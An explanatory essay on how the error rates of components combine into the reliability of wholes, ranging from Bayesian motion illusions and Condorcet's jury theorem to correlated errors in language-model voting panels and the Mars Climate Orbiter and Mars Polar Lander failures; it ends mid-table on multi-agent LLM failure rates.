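An object passes at a speed of 10, and the measurement happens to be exactly 10. If the signal is clear, with a noise variance of 1, the estimate is 10 × 25/26, or about 9.6. If it is faint, with a noise variance of 25, the estimate is 10 × 25/50, which is 5. The system follows the same rule both times, but in the second case it halves an accurate measurement.

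To test the model, Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint rhombuses that ranged from thin to fat, and asked them to indicate the direction of motion with a mouse. The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the spread of expected speeds. With that number set by hand, the model's predictions closely matched people's answers. More impressively, no value of the number would make the model predict that people see thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones, or faint ones more accurately than sharp ones. The model also reproduced the pattern of earlier results by other researchers. In one earlier experiment, people judged whether slanted lines were moving up or down. When the lines were faint, people did far worse than chance because they saw downward-moving lines as moving up, an error the model reproduces.

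Weiss and colleagues concluded that many motion illusions come from a sensible overall strategy rather than from imprecise components, although people usually explain such illusions as the errors of an imprecise mechanism. In a commentary on the study, Geisler remarked that the illusions may be exactly what one would expect from a rational perceptual system.

The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The model did not accurately predict how much slower faint stripes look, and the fit improved only when researchers added a step that converts the image's contrast into perceived contrast. The model also does not predict an earlier finding that faint stripes look faster than sharp ones when they flicker more than eight times a second. The researcher who reported this could not reproduce it with a different method and suspected that the original method was at fault. Weiss and colleagues also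 acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for their assumptions about noise and slow motion. The estimate is optimal only if those assumptions are roughly true, and the same rule would do badly in a world where most things moved fast. Weiss and colleagues proposed measuring how things actually move and checking whether people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint patterns also make larger mistakes about direction, as the model implies if its adjustable number varies only from person to person.

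### Best on average, wrong this time

A system can make the best possible estimate and still make an error, because "best" describes the rule that produces the estimate. A rule is best if it keeps errors small on average over all the cases it will be used for. The error in a particular case is the difference between the estimate and the true speed in that case.

Suppose the signal is always faint. A system that used each measurement as its estimate would have an average squared error of 25, the variance of the noise. The best rule halves every measurement, and its average squared error over all the speeds in the environment is 12.5. For an object moving at 2, the rule's estimates average 1 with a variance of 6.25, so the average squared error is 1² + 6.25, or 7.25. For an object moving at 10, they average 5 and the average squared error is 5² + 6.25, or 31.25, which is worse than using the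 measurement unchanged. The rule does worse for any speed above about 8.7 in either direction, which is roughly one case in twelve, but it is better overall because it does so much better in the other eleven.

As with the frog, whether the estimate of 5 is false depends on its content. If the percept means "it is moving at 5", it is false. But Bayes' rule assigns probabilities to a range of speeds, centred in this example on 5 with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The percept could therefore mean "probably about 5, give or take 3.5", and a true speed of 10 would be surprising but would not contradict it. Weiss and colleagues used only the centre of the range and left it to future experiments to test whether human perception reflects the rest.

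### Illusions that survive knowing better

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are equally long, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that point the opposite way. The line with the fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both lines and knows they are equal. The visual system does not use that knowledge.

In *Encapsulated Failures*, Jenkin (2025) explains persistent illusions by informational encapsulation. A system is encapsulated if it can draw only on information stored within it. Her example is a pencil that looks bent in a glass of water, even to someone who understands how water refracts light. She adds that each glance automatically produces a brief belief that the pencil is bent. Encapsulation explains why the illusion persists, but not why it arises. It can also help a system work quickly, because the system uses only its own information.

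Philosophers disagree about whether failures of this kind are irrational. On the view Jenkin calls Lenience, beliefs need not respond to reasons that encapsulation puts out of reach. Its supporters can argue that nobody should have to do what they cannot do. On the opposite view, Austerity, the structure of our minds is part of who we are and is no excuse. Jenkin thinks neither view fits our judgments. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He may have picked up these beliefs in different situations and never compared them. Lenience would excuse him even though he was plainly irrational. Austerity is too harsh because someone who sees a straight pencil as bent does not seem irrational at all.

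Jenkin proposes that the more encapsulated a system is, the less irrational its failures are. Lewis needed only to think about his beliefs together, so he has little excuse. A person who knows she is good at her job but cannot stop feeling inadequate has more of an excuse, because feelings take longer to change. Vision is strongly encapsulated in the moment, though years of practice can alter it, as when chess masters learn to see available moves at a glance. Jenkin concludes that illusions we know about make us at most very slightly irrational. She acknowledges that her argument relies on intuitions about such cases, which might be wrong. A person who has just measured two lines also may not believe, even briefly, that they differ in length, in which case there is no irrational belief to excuse. That depends partly on whether the belief belongs to the person or only to the visual system.

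### Should we expect animals to have false beliefs?

Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, accept that natural selection favors animals that make fewer errors, provided the animals all form beliefs about the same propositions and gain the same benefits from being right. Even then, selection can only work with the variation that exists, so it can't reduce error unless some animals are already more accurate than others.

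But animals can differ in which propositions they form beliefs about. Roche and Sober compare two frogs. The safe frog does not distinguish flies from pellets. Whenever it sees either, it believes "fly or pellet" and eats the object. The risky frog tries to tell them apart, sometimes gets it wrong, and eats only what it believes to be a fly. Both frogs always recognise when neither is present.

Suppose that 20 flies and 60 pellets go past, that eating a fly is worth 2 points and that eating a pellet costs 3. The safe frog never has a false belief. It gains 40 points from the flies and loses 180 from the pellets, and so ends up at minus 140. If the risky frog misidentifies one fly in ten and one pellet in ten, it eats 18 flies and 6 pellets. It gains 36 points, loses 18 and finishes at plus 18, with eight false beliefs. In general, the risky frog does better if

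cost of a pellet × share of pellets × chance of recognising one > benefit of a fly × share of flies × chance of mistaking one for a pellet

The left side is the harm that the risky frog avoids by refusing pellets, and the right side is the food it misses by refusing flies. If pellets are common and harmful enough, the risky frog can have the advantage even when it misidentifies most of what it sees. The false beliefs don't help the frog. They result from making a useful distinction imperfectly, and a frog that made the same distinction without error would do better still.

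Roche and Sober present this as a possibility and do not claim that any actual animal follows either strategy. But they think the conditions are common in nature, because many animals live among more bad food than good, and a bad meal often harms an animal more than a good one helps it. They conclude that animals with beliefs probably have some false ones.

They also conjecture that brains make errors for the same reason that good scientific models do. A curve with fifteen adjustable parameters can pass through any fifteen measurements, but it often predicts the next one badly because it has fitted the noise as well as the pattern. A straight line that allows for error misses many of the points and may still predict better. The Akaike Information Criterion, a standard statistical score, takes the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the data and subtracts the number of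 adjustable parameters. The curve gives the data a probability of 1, so it scores 0 − 15, or −15. If the line, which has three parameters, gives the data a probability of two thirds, it gets a better score of about −3.4. A frog whose brain used simple models might likewise predict better overall but be wrong about some of the cases it had already met.

The same score could help scientists decide what a frog's state means, assuming the state means whatever makes it more likely to occur. They would record how often the state occurs when there are flies, pellets, both or neither. They would then compare a model in which only flies cause the state with one in which flies and pellets cause it equally. Each model has one adjustable parameter, so the one that fits the records better gets the better score. If pellets rarely trigger the state, the fly-only model fits better, so the state means "fly"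 and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. If pellets trigger it as often as flies do, the state means "fly or pellet" and the frog is right.

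## How the error rates of parts combine

A frog that mistakes a pellet for a fly has made a single judgment. Most minds and machines reach conclusions by combining many judgments or steps, and the conclusion can be wrong much more or much less often than any one of them.

### When every step has to be right

Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each right 99 per cent of the time, and the answer is right only if every step is. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 per cent. For all the steps to be right 99 per cent of the time, each could fail only about once in 10,000 times. The same rule applies to a test that gives a language model credit only when every word of its answer matches the expected one.

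Von Neumann's 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* described this as the most difficult feature of computing machines. A large computation might take a billion elementary steps, and he guessed that a single error in any of nearly 30 per cent of them could ruin the result. To have an even chance of success, such a machine could make only about one error per 430 million steps. Radar may also involve billions of operations, but they repeat the same measurement, so each mistake usually affects the result only in proportion to its share of the total.

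A chain that contains a mistake can still end with the right answer. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, considered a memory cell that has to renew its signal in every cycle. Suppose the cell stores a yes or a no and flips it by mistake in 1 per cent of cycles. The chance that it never flips in 100 cycles is 36.6 per cent, but the chance that it ends with the right answer is 56.6 per cent, because a second flip undoes the first. Over many more cycles that chance falls to 50 per cent, and the cell's content no longer depends on what it originally stored.

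The product rule also assumes that steps fail independently. If all 100 steps fail on the same occasions, the whole calculation succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If no two steps fail together, each one spoils a different 1 per cent of the runs and the calculation never succeeds. Error correlation, the degree to which components go wrong on the same cases, therefore makes a chain more reliable.

### Reliable if the inputs are true

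Goldman's conditionally reliable processes, which are mostly right when their inputs are true, can also form chains. Suppose someone remembers when a train leaves and how long it takes, and adds the two to work out when it arrives. If each memory is right 90 per cent of the time, the addition is right 95 per cent of the time when the memories are right, and the errors are independent, all three are right 77 per cent of the time. The addition is still 95 per cent reliable, but we cannot tell how often the answer is true without also knowing how reliable the memories are.

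Goldman held that a belief is justified if a conditionally reliable process produces it from beliefs that are themselves justified. If 90 per cent counts as reliable enough, a chain of seven such steps can satisfy this rule at every step, even though the chance that all seven are right is 48 per cent. We could instead judge the chain as a single process and find it unreliable, but then we would have to decide where one process ends and the next begins, which is the generality problem again.

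### The lottery and the preface

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg described a fair lottery with exactly one winning ticket. If there are 1,000 tickets, the belief that any given ticket will lose has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, but the belief that all of them will lose is certainly false.

David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox is about ordinary beliefs. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She also knows she makes mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book must contain some errors. If the book makes 300 statements, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 5 per cent. So her preface is reasonable, but it contradicts the rest of the book taken together.

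The lottery shows that three attractive principles conflict:

1. It is rational to believe any claim that is probable enough.
2. If it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe their conjunction, the single claim that both are true.
3. It is never rational to believe something one knows to be false.

The first principle implies that we should believe of each ticket that it will lose. Applying the second repeatedly implies that we should believe they will all lose, which violates the third.

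Kyburg gave up the second principle. He thought we could believe each claim about a ticket without joining them into a single claim. This creates a problem for arguments with several premises, because we normally think that someone who accepts all the premises of a valid argument should accept its conclusion. The problem is small for short arguments, since the chance that the conclusion is false is never more than the sum of the chances that each premise is false. With three premises at 99 per cent each, the conclusion is at least 97 per cent likely, even if the errors are correlated, but with 100 such premises there is no guaranteed minimum above zero.

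Other philosophers reject the first principle. Some say that a high probability is not enough for belief when the evidence is purely statistical. This would explain why we believe a football score in a newspaper, though newspapers probably misprint more than one score in a thousand, but hesitate to believe outright that our lottery ticket has lost. It does not resolve the preface paradox, because the author's evidence for each statement is not purely statistical. Hannes Leitgeb argues that rational belief depends partly on which possibilities a person is distinguishing. Someone who asks only whether ticket 7 will win may believe that it will lose, but someone who considers all 1,000 possible winners separately may not. Richard Jeffrey preferred to do without plain belief and speak only of degrees of confidence. The paradox then disappears, because the author is 99 per cent confident of each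 statement and 5 per cent confident that they are all true.

Kyburg's response seems the most natural for reliability. A process that is right 99 per cent of the time gives us reason to trust each output, but not to trust that a long list of outputs contains no mistakes.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

If three independent components are each right 90 per cent of the time, all three are right in 72.9 per cent of cases. If they answer the same yes-or-no question and the system takes the majority answer, the system is also right when exactly two of them are, which happens in another 24.3 per cent of cases. The system is therefore right 97.2 per cent of the time.

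Von Neumann used this fact to show how to build dependable machines from undependable parts. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025), he had guessed that this must be possible because animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy components. In the design he described in his 1952 lectures, published in 1956, three copies of a machine work on the same problem, and a component called a majority organ passes on the answer that at least two of them give.

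The majority organ can fail too. Suppose it gives the opposite of the majority answer with probability ε, and each input is independently wrong with probability η. At least two inputs are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the inputs mislead a working organ, or if the organ fails when most of its inputs are right, which gives

new error rate = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

We can treat the whole arrangement as one machine, make three copies of it and add another majority organ. The table shows the results if the original machines are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

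| Rounds of voting | Organ fails 1% of the time | Organ fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 30.9% |
| Many | 1.03% | 50% |

Voting helps only if the organ that takes the vote fails less than one sixth of the time. If three inputs are each right 51 per cent of the time, a perfect vote multiplies their one-point lead over chance by about 1.5. The organ's own failures multiply the lead by 1 − 2ε, where ε is its failure rate. When ε is one sixth, this second factor is two thirds, and the two cancel. For more reliable inputs, a perfect vote multiplies the lead by less than 1.5, so the output of an organ that fails one sixth of the time is less reliable than its inputs.

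The limit depends on the components. Sun extends the calculation to organs with more inputs, and the resulting formula gives a limit of about 23 per cent for five inputs and 30 per cent for nine. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) gives a limit of about 8.9 per cent for components with two inputs, at least in networks where each component sends its output to only one place.

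A whole computer is harder to protect from error than a single answer, because most of its components combine signals that are supposed to differ. Von Neumann's proof for an arbitrary machine required components that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time, although he noted that more rounds of voting would allow a higher failure rate. His method also roughly triples the number of parts for each extra step in the machine's longest chain, so a chain of 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion parts, which he called impractical.

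He therefore proposed sending each signal along a large bundle of wires. A bundle counts as yes if nearly all its wires are active and no if hardly any are. Ordinary operations blur the signal. For example, if two bundles each have four of their five wires active and a third has none, taking the majority wire by wire may leave only three wires active, which is neither a clear yes nor a clear no. The machine therefore needs extra components that push each bundle back towards all or none. With enough wires, the chance of an error in the final result can be made as small as one likes without making any component more reliable.

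A whole can be reliable even if its parts are not, provided the parts are not too unreliable and do not fail together. Von Neumann assumed that failures were independent, but recognised that it would be more realistic to let malfunctions depend on one another. Without independence, he could guarantee only that the output's error rate was no more than ε + 3η, a bound higher than the error rate of the inputs. Copying a machine also gives no protection against a bad rule, since three copies of the program that generalises from 3, 5 and 7 will all classify 9 as prime.

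### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet had applied the same arithmetic to voters in 1785. His theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: all the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they vote independently, and each picks exactly one option. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, with the probability approaching certainty.

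If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time, in a group of 25 about 85 per cent and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and the majority in a group of 25 is right about 15 per cent of the time.

When voters differ in competence, a majority vote can be less reliable than the best voter alone, even if their errors are completely independent. For example, if three such voters are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 79.2 per cent of the time.

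Real voters are rarely independent. They may influence one another, but even voters who never meet can make the same mistakes, because they learned from the same sources or because some questions mislead nearly everyone.

### How many votes do correlated voters count for?

Suppose there are N voters, and the errors of every pair have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two voters err on exactly the same questions. The proportion of voters who are wrong then varies from question to question as much as it would among

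N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent voters. With 25 voters and a correlation of 0.5, this is 25 ÷ 13, or about 1.9. The number can never exceed 1/r, so even a million such voters would count as no more than 2.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose we score each voter 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and each score has variance v. The average of N independent scores then has variance v/N. If each pair of scores has correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The formula therefore measures how much noise averaging removes, but not how often the majority is right.

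We can see the difference by comparing two large crowds whose members vote independently on any given question. In the first crowd, each member has an 85 per cent chance of being right on half the questions and a 55 per cent chance on the rest. In the second, each member has a 77.5 per cent chance on four-fifths of the questions and a 40 per cent chance on the rest. In both crowds, the average member is right 70 per cent of the time and the correlation between errors is about 0.107. By the formula, each crowd is therefore equivalent to at most about nine independent voters of the same average accuracy, whose majority would be right 90 per cent of the time. But if the crowds are large enough, the first crowd's majority is right on nearly every question, while the second's is right on only about 80 per cent.

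In this example the errors are correlated only because some questions are harder than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) make this point about repeated answers from one language model in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. The correlation measures how much difficulty varies across the questions and does not imply that the answers affect each other. It will therefore change with a different set of questions. An average correlation can also hide which voters fail together, so *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) treats the average separately from the full pattern of pairwise correlations.

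Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the majority's error rate directly, using a more specific model. Each voter's judgment depends on a hidden score, which combines a part that all the voters share with a private part. Adding voters averages out the private parts but not the shared one. An infinitely large majority is therefore still wrong with probability

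Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

where p is each voter's accuracy (above one half), ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, the majority is wrong about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single voter. (When it is positive, ρ is larger than the correlation r between the errors themselves, so the two should not be compared directly.)

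Correlation also makes unanimity weaker evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they were independent, they would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a hidden correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5, about once in 66.

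### Measurements on language models

Researchers can test these formulas on language models by asking many of them the same questions. A simple committee can also be formed by asking one model several times, with some randomness added to its answers. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged each item four times. The median hidden correlation between repeated votes by the same model was 1.00, and taking a majority of three such votes brought almost no benefit. Between openly available models from different families, the hidden correlation averaged about 0.6.

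Li and Hai then estimated accuracies and correlations from half the items and used them to predict how committees would do on the other half. These predictions explained 97 per cent of the variation in committee performance, compared with 84 per cent for predictions that assumed independent errors. Allowing for correlation mattered less when they chose how many votes a committee should require. Their measure of loss, which takes account of how bad each kind of mistake is, fell from 60.25 under simple majority to 52.50 when they chose the number of votes as if errors were independent, and to 50.77 when they took correlation into account.

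Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 fairly small models on mathematics, science and general knowledge, with up to 30 answers per question from each model. The correlation between a model's errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, so 30 answers counted as only 1.07 to 1.53 independent ones. The chance that at least one answer was right rose considerably with more answers, from 34.3 per cent with one to 54.4 per cent with 30 on a set of school mathematics problems. But going from 2 answers to 30 improved the accuracy of voting by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. Voting selects the answer a model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, asking more times makes the wrong result more certain. Most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning. The two that reasoned first had less correlated errors and gained more from voting, 7.2 and 2.8 points.

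Developers also use panels of models to grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of 1,000 questions. Two of the sets asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the third asked which of two explanations was more plausible. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. On the first set, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

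| Set of questions | Panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| First set of sentence pairs | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Second set of sentence pairs | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choice of explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

A panel can do worse than its best member simply because the other members are worse, so this comparison alone does not show that correlated errors are to blame. Kohli has better evidence from a simulation of judges who had the same individual error rates but voted independently. The simulated panel was right about 94 per cent of the time on the first set, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

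Some of the shortfall may come from questions that are hard for everyone, but grouping questions by how much the human annotators disagreed explained only 7 per cent of it, or 13.5 per cent with finer groups. The rest could come from questions that are especially hard for models. When people are divided on a question, nine models that side with the minority are not clearly wrong.

Other panels have done no better. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, had 16 small models check whether answers were correct, with 64,824 judgments for each setting. They tried every jury of three from the top five judges. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions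 and the best model on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but differences in the models' accuracy could also have contributed.

Matching its best member is a demanding standard for a panel, because one may not know in advance which member is best. Fortuna and Bertalanič's best mixed panel of five models scored 83.2 per cent, below its strongest member's 86.8 per cent but 22 points above its members' average.

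Some groups are more accurate than their best member. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes using one model in three ways to classify speakers at city council meetings. The three methods were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of the three was right 87.7 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 94.3 per cent of the time, so correlation removed most of the possible gain. For rough numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging across five models gave a smaller error than the best model alone, because their errors partly cancelled out.

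Giving some members more weight than others may also help. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events from online prediction markets. He used 160 earlier questions to learn how to weight the models, then tested the weights on 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended. The weighted forecasts were more accurate than simple averages and than any single model's forecasts. In contrast, Kohli found that weighting judges by their accuracy, or using other established methods of combining votes, recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall relative to independent voting. The results may differ partly because Douven's models gave probabilities, which carry more information than votes. However, if all the models are confidently wrong about the same question, no weighted average will be right.

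## When a guarantee about the parts does carry over to the whole

Voting can make errors rarer, but it seldom rules them out. Logic can offer a stronger guarantee. The parts of a proof are its steps from one statement to the next, and if every step preserves truth, no proof can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, however long it is.

### Rules that preserve truth

Logicians call a rule of inference sound if it never yields a false statement from true ones. One such rule lets us infer "the street is wet" from "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining". A derivation is a list of statements in which each line is either a premise or follows by a rule from earlier lines, and a theorem is the last line of a derivation. If every premise is true and every rule is sound, every theorem is true.

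The proof is by induction on the length of the derivation:

1. A derivation with one line contains only a premise, because there are no earlier lines for a rule to work on. That line is true.
2. Suppose that every line is true in any derivation of n lines. The first n lines of a derivation with n + 1 lines are themselves a derivation, so they are true. The last line is either a premise or follows from true lines by a rule that preserves truth, so it is true as well.
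3. Since the claim holds for one line, it holds for two, and therefore for three, and so on for any length.

Applying a sound rule correctly a hundred times adds no risk of error, whereas a hundred independent steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time will probably include a mistake.

A sound rule guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. From "every odd number above 1 is prime" and "9 is an odd number above 1", a sound rule yields "9 is prime", which is false. The program that reached this conclusion from 3, 5 and 7 had a different flaw, since generalising from three cases does not preserve truth. The guarantee also covers a conclusion only in the sense it had in the derivation. For example, a timetable program adds a two-hour flight to a 7:00 departure and prints 9:00, which is correct in the departure city's time. If the destination is an hour ahead, a driver who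 reads 9:00 as local time will reach the airport an hour early.

Soundness does not ensure that a system will answer a question, either, since a system that proves nothing is sound. The proof also covers only the rules, so a computer with a loose wire could still misapply them.

### Contracts between components

In the early 1980s, computer scientists including Cliff Jones, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy developed a similar way of reasoning about programs that run at the same time. Checking such a system as a whole is often impractical because ten components, each with 100 possible states, have 10²⁰ combined states.

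Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each component a contract with two parts. The assumption is a condition on the component's inputs, and the guarantee is what the component will output whenever the assumption holds. Engineers first check each component against its own contract. They then discharge each assumption by proving that the other components, or the surroundings, will make it true. If they discharge every assumption, all the guarantees hold, and they can use them to prove that the whole system is safe.

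In the frost warning, the thermometer's guarantee is that it sends the room temperature in Celsius, and the alarm's assumption is that it receives the temperature in Fahrenheit. To discharge that assumption, we would have to prove that a correct Celsius reading is also a correct Fahrenheit reading, which is true only at minus 40, where the two scales meet. The proof fails because the units don't match, which is also the fault in the system. If we add a converter that multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, the alarm receives 68 instead of 20, its assumption holds, and it stays silent.

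The method would have missed the fault if the contracts had specified only "a number". Both devices would have met their contracts and the assumption would have been easy to verify, but the alarm would still have reported frost in a warm room.

Circular contracts need care. Suppose two devices feed each other, and each has the contract "if the input is 0, the output is 0". We can't conclude that the first outputs 0 because the second does, and the second because the first does, since both devices would also meet their contracts by outputting 1 forever. The argument becomes valid if we put the steps in order. Suppose both devices start at 0, and each outputs 0 at the next step if its input has been 0 so far. Then both output 0 at the first step, therefore at the second, and so on, by the same induction that proves soundness.

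Ordering the steps this way can show that something bad never happens, but it does not by itself show that something good eventually will. For example, if each of two programs guarantees to send a message once it has received one from the other, both can keep their guarantees by waiting forever.

### Two lost spacecraft

The frost warning resembles a real accident, NASA's loss of the weather satellite Mars Climate Orbiter as it was going into orbit in September 1999. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a program on the ground calculated how hard each thruster firing had pushed the spacecraft in pound-seconds, but the navigators' models used newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' figures for the pushes were too small by that factor.

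Each error was slight, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, because sunlight on the orbiter's lopsided solar panel turned the spacecraft. The last course correction was meant to bring it within 226 kilometres of Mars. An hour before arrival, the navigators estimated that it might come as close as 110 kilometres. After the loss, they calculated that it had been heading for 57 kilometres, and they did not think it could survive below 80.

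The orbiter failure came from a faulty component, so unlike the frost warning, it was not a case of good parts forming a bad whole. The interface documents required metric units, and the people who modelled the trajectory assumed metric units, so the contracts matched, but the ground program broke its contract. Nobody caught the fault, although one of the navigators' methods had consistently put the orbiter closer to the planet than the others did.

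NASA lost Mars Polar Lander ten weeks later. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the findings of a board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission. The board concluded that the lander's engines had probably shut down too early. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not exclude other causes, but it had little doubt about this one. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so its software shut them down as soon as one leg touched the ground. JPL describes how this could go wrong:

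1. At about 1,500 metres, the three legs unfold. The movement can make the touchdown sensor in a leg give a brief false signal.
2. The software reads each sensor 100 times a second. If it gets two touchdown readings in a row, it records that the leg has touched down.
3. At 40 metres, the software checks whether any sensor is signalling touchdown, so that it can ignore that sensor as faulty. The false signals have long since stopped, so every sensor passes.
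4. The software now has permission to stop the engines. The record of a touchdown at 1,500 metres is still in its memory, so it stops them.

The lander would have hit the ground at about 20 metres per second instead of the planned 2.5. A false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more always produces two readings in a row, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never does. Both times engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander in a cold chamber, at least one leg gave a signal that would have shut down the engines.

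It is less clear whether each part met its own specification. The sensors behaved as their engineers knew they would. Under the requirements for the whole lander, the software could not use the sensor readings until the lander was near the ground, a limit first set at 12 metres and later changed to 40. But engineers left this rule out when they turned those requirements into requirements for the software. As the remaining requirements specified, the program rejected any sensor that was signalling touchdown when the check began, and stopped the engines after two touchdown readings in a row from a good sensor. The program arguably met the specification its programmers had, but it violated the requirements for the lander.

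Even the missing clause did not mention false signals. A test on 16 June 1997 had revealed them, but when programmers and engineers reviewed the code two weeks later, the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. The program relied on an unwritten assumption that two touchdown readings in a row mean the lander is on the ground. The programmers of the next lander fixed the problem with one line that clears the record before each new check.

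### Are reliable components enough for safety?

Leveson uses Mars Polar Lander as an example in *Engineering a Safer World*, where she argues that reliable components are neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Components that meet their requirements can still interact dangerously, and a system with unreliable components can be safe if it is designed to fail harmlessly. On many trains, for instance, a leak in the air pipe makes the brakes come on, so the train is late but nobody is hurt. Leveson therefore recommends starting from constraints on the whole system, such as "the engines must not stop before touchdown", and making sure that something enforces each one.

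Perrow had reached a gloomier view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), partly by studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed. The light was working, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve. Perrow called an accident a system accident if several failures, perhaps all minor, combined in a way that nobody had foreseen. He expected such accidents in systems with both interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in unfamiliar or hidden ways, and tight coupling, where one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for anyone to step in. He thought that accidents in such systems were inevitable in the long run, and that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding interactions. Critics have complained that he gave no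 clear way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes his prediction hard to test.

Reliability engineers also have methods for analyzing whole systems. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it, including design errors and interactions. Before the lander arrived at Mars, a team of more than 50 senior experts at JPL built a fault tree that included a false touchdown signal. JPL reports that the team stopped worrying about the signal when the contractor described how the software worked and how it had tested the software. The software did not work as intended. The team had identified the danger with the fault tree, but relied on the contractor's description when it needed a test.

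After the loss, a fault tree led engineers to a second error. If the lander heard nothing from Earth for long enough, its software was supposed to switch to a backup receiver. But after landing, the software would not start its countdown until it had received a command. If the main receiver had failed on the way down, no command could have arrived, and this part of the software would have waited forever. (A separate timed sequence might still have made the switch.)

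A reliability engineer could also deny that the lander's software was reliable, since it violated a requirement for the lander as a whole. That is a reasonable use of the word, but Leveson's practical point still holds. If a component counts as reliable only when it does what the whole system needs, engineers cannot establish its reliability by testing it against its own specification, which is how they usually test components.

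### Systems built from language models

Developers now build systems from several agents, each a language model with software that lets it use tools and pass on messages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", even when one organisation controls them all. Agents can pass on errors, misunderstand each other, share weaknesses, agree too readily, misjudge what other agents know, or do their own task at the expense of the common one.

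Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts fifteen kinds of failure into three groups. Some arise inside the model, such as invented facts. Some come from the text it receives, such as when a conversation gets so long that the early instructions drop out. Others come from its connection to other software, such as when a model tries to use a tool that does not exist. Vinay concludes that these are all failures of systems and not of models. That seems too strong, because failures in the first group arise inside the model.

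Lists like these help engineers decide what to look for, but engineers need measurements to estimate how often a system will fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, studied a system that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical. One agent finds the right web page, another captures it as images, and a third reads the images and lists the hazard codes. The researchers replaced the third agent with three different models and a majority vote on each code. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of how one failure can lead to another with probabilities attached, to calculate how often the vote would fail. Each model read the pages for nine chemicals ten times.

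| Arrangement | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.05–3.6% |
| Middle model alone | 8.2–12.6% |
| Worst model alone | 33.9–37.7% |
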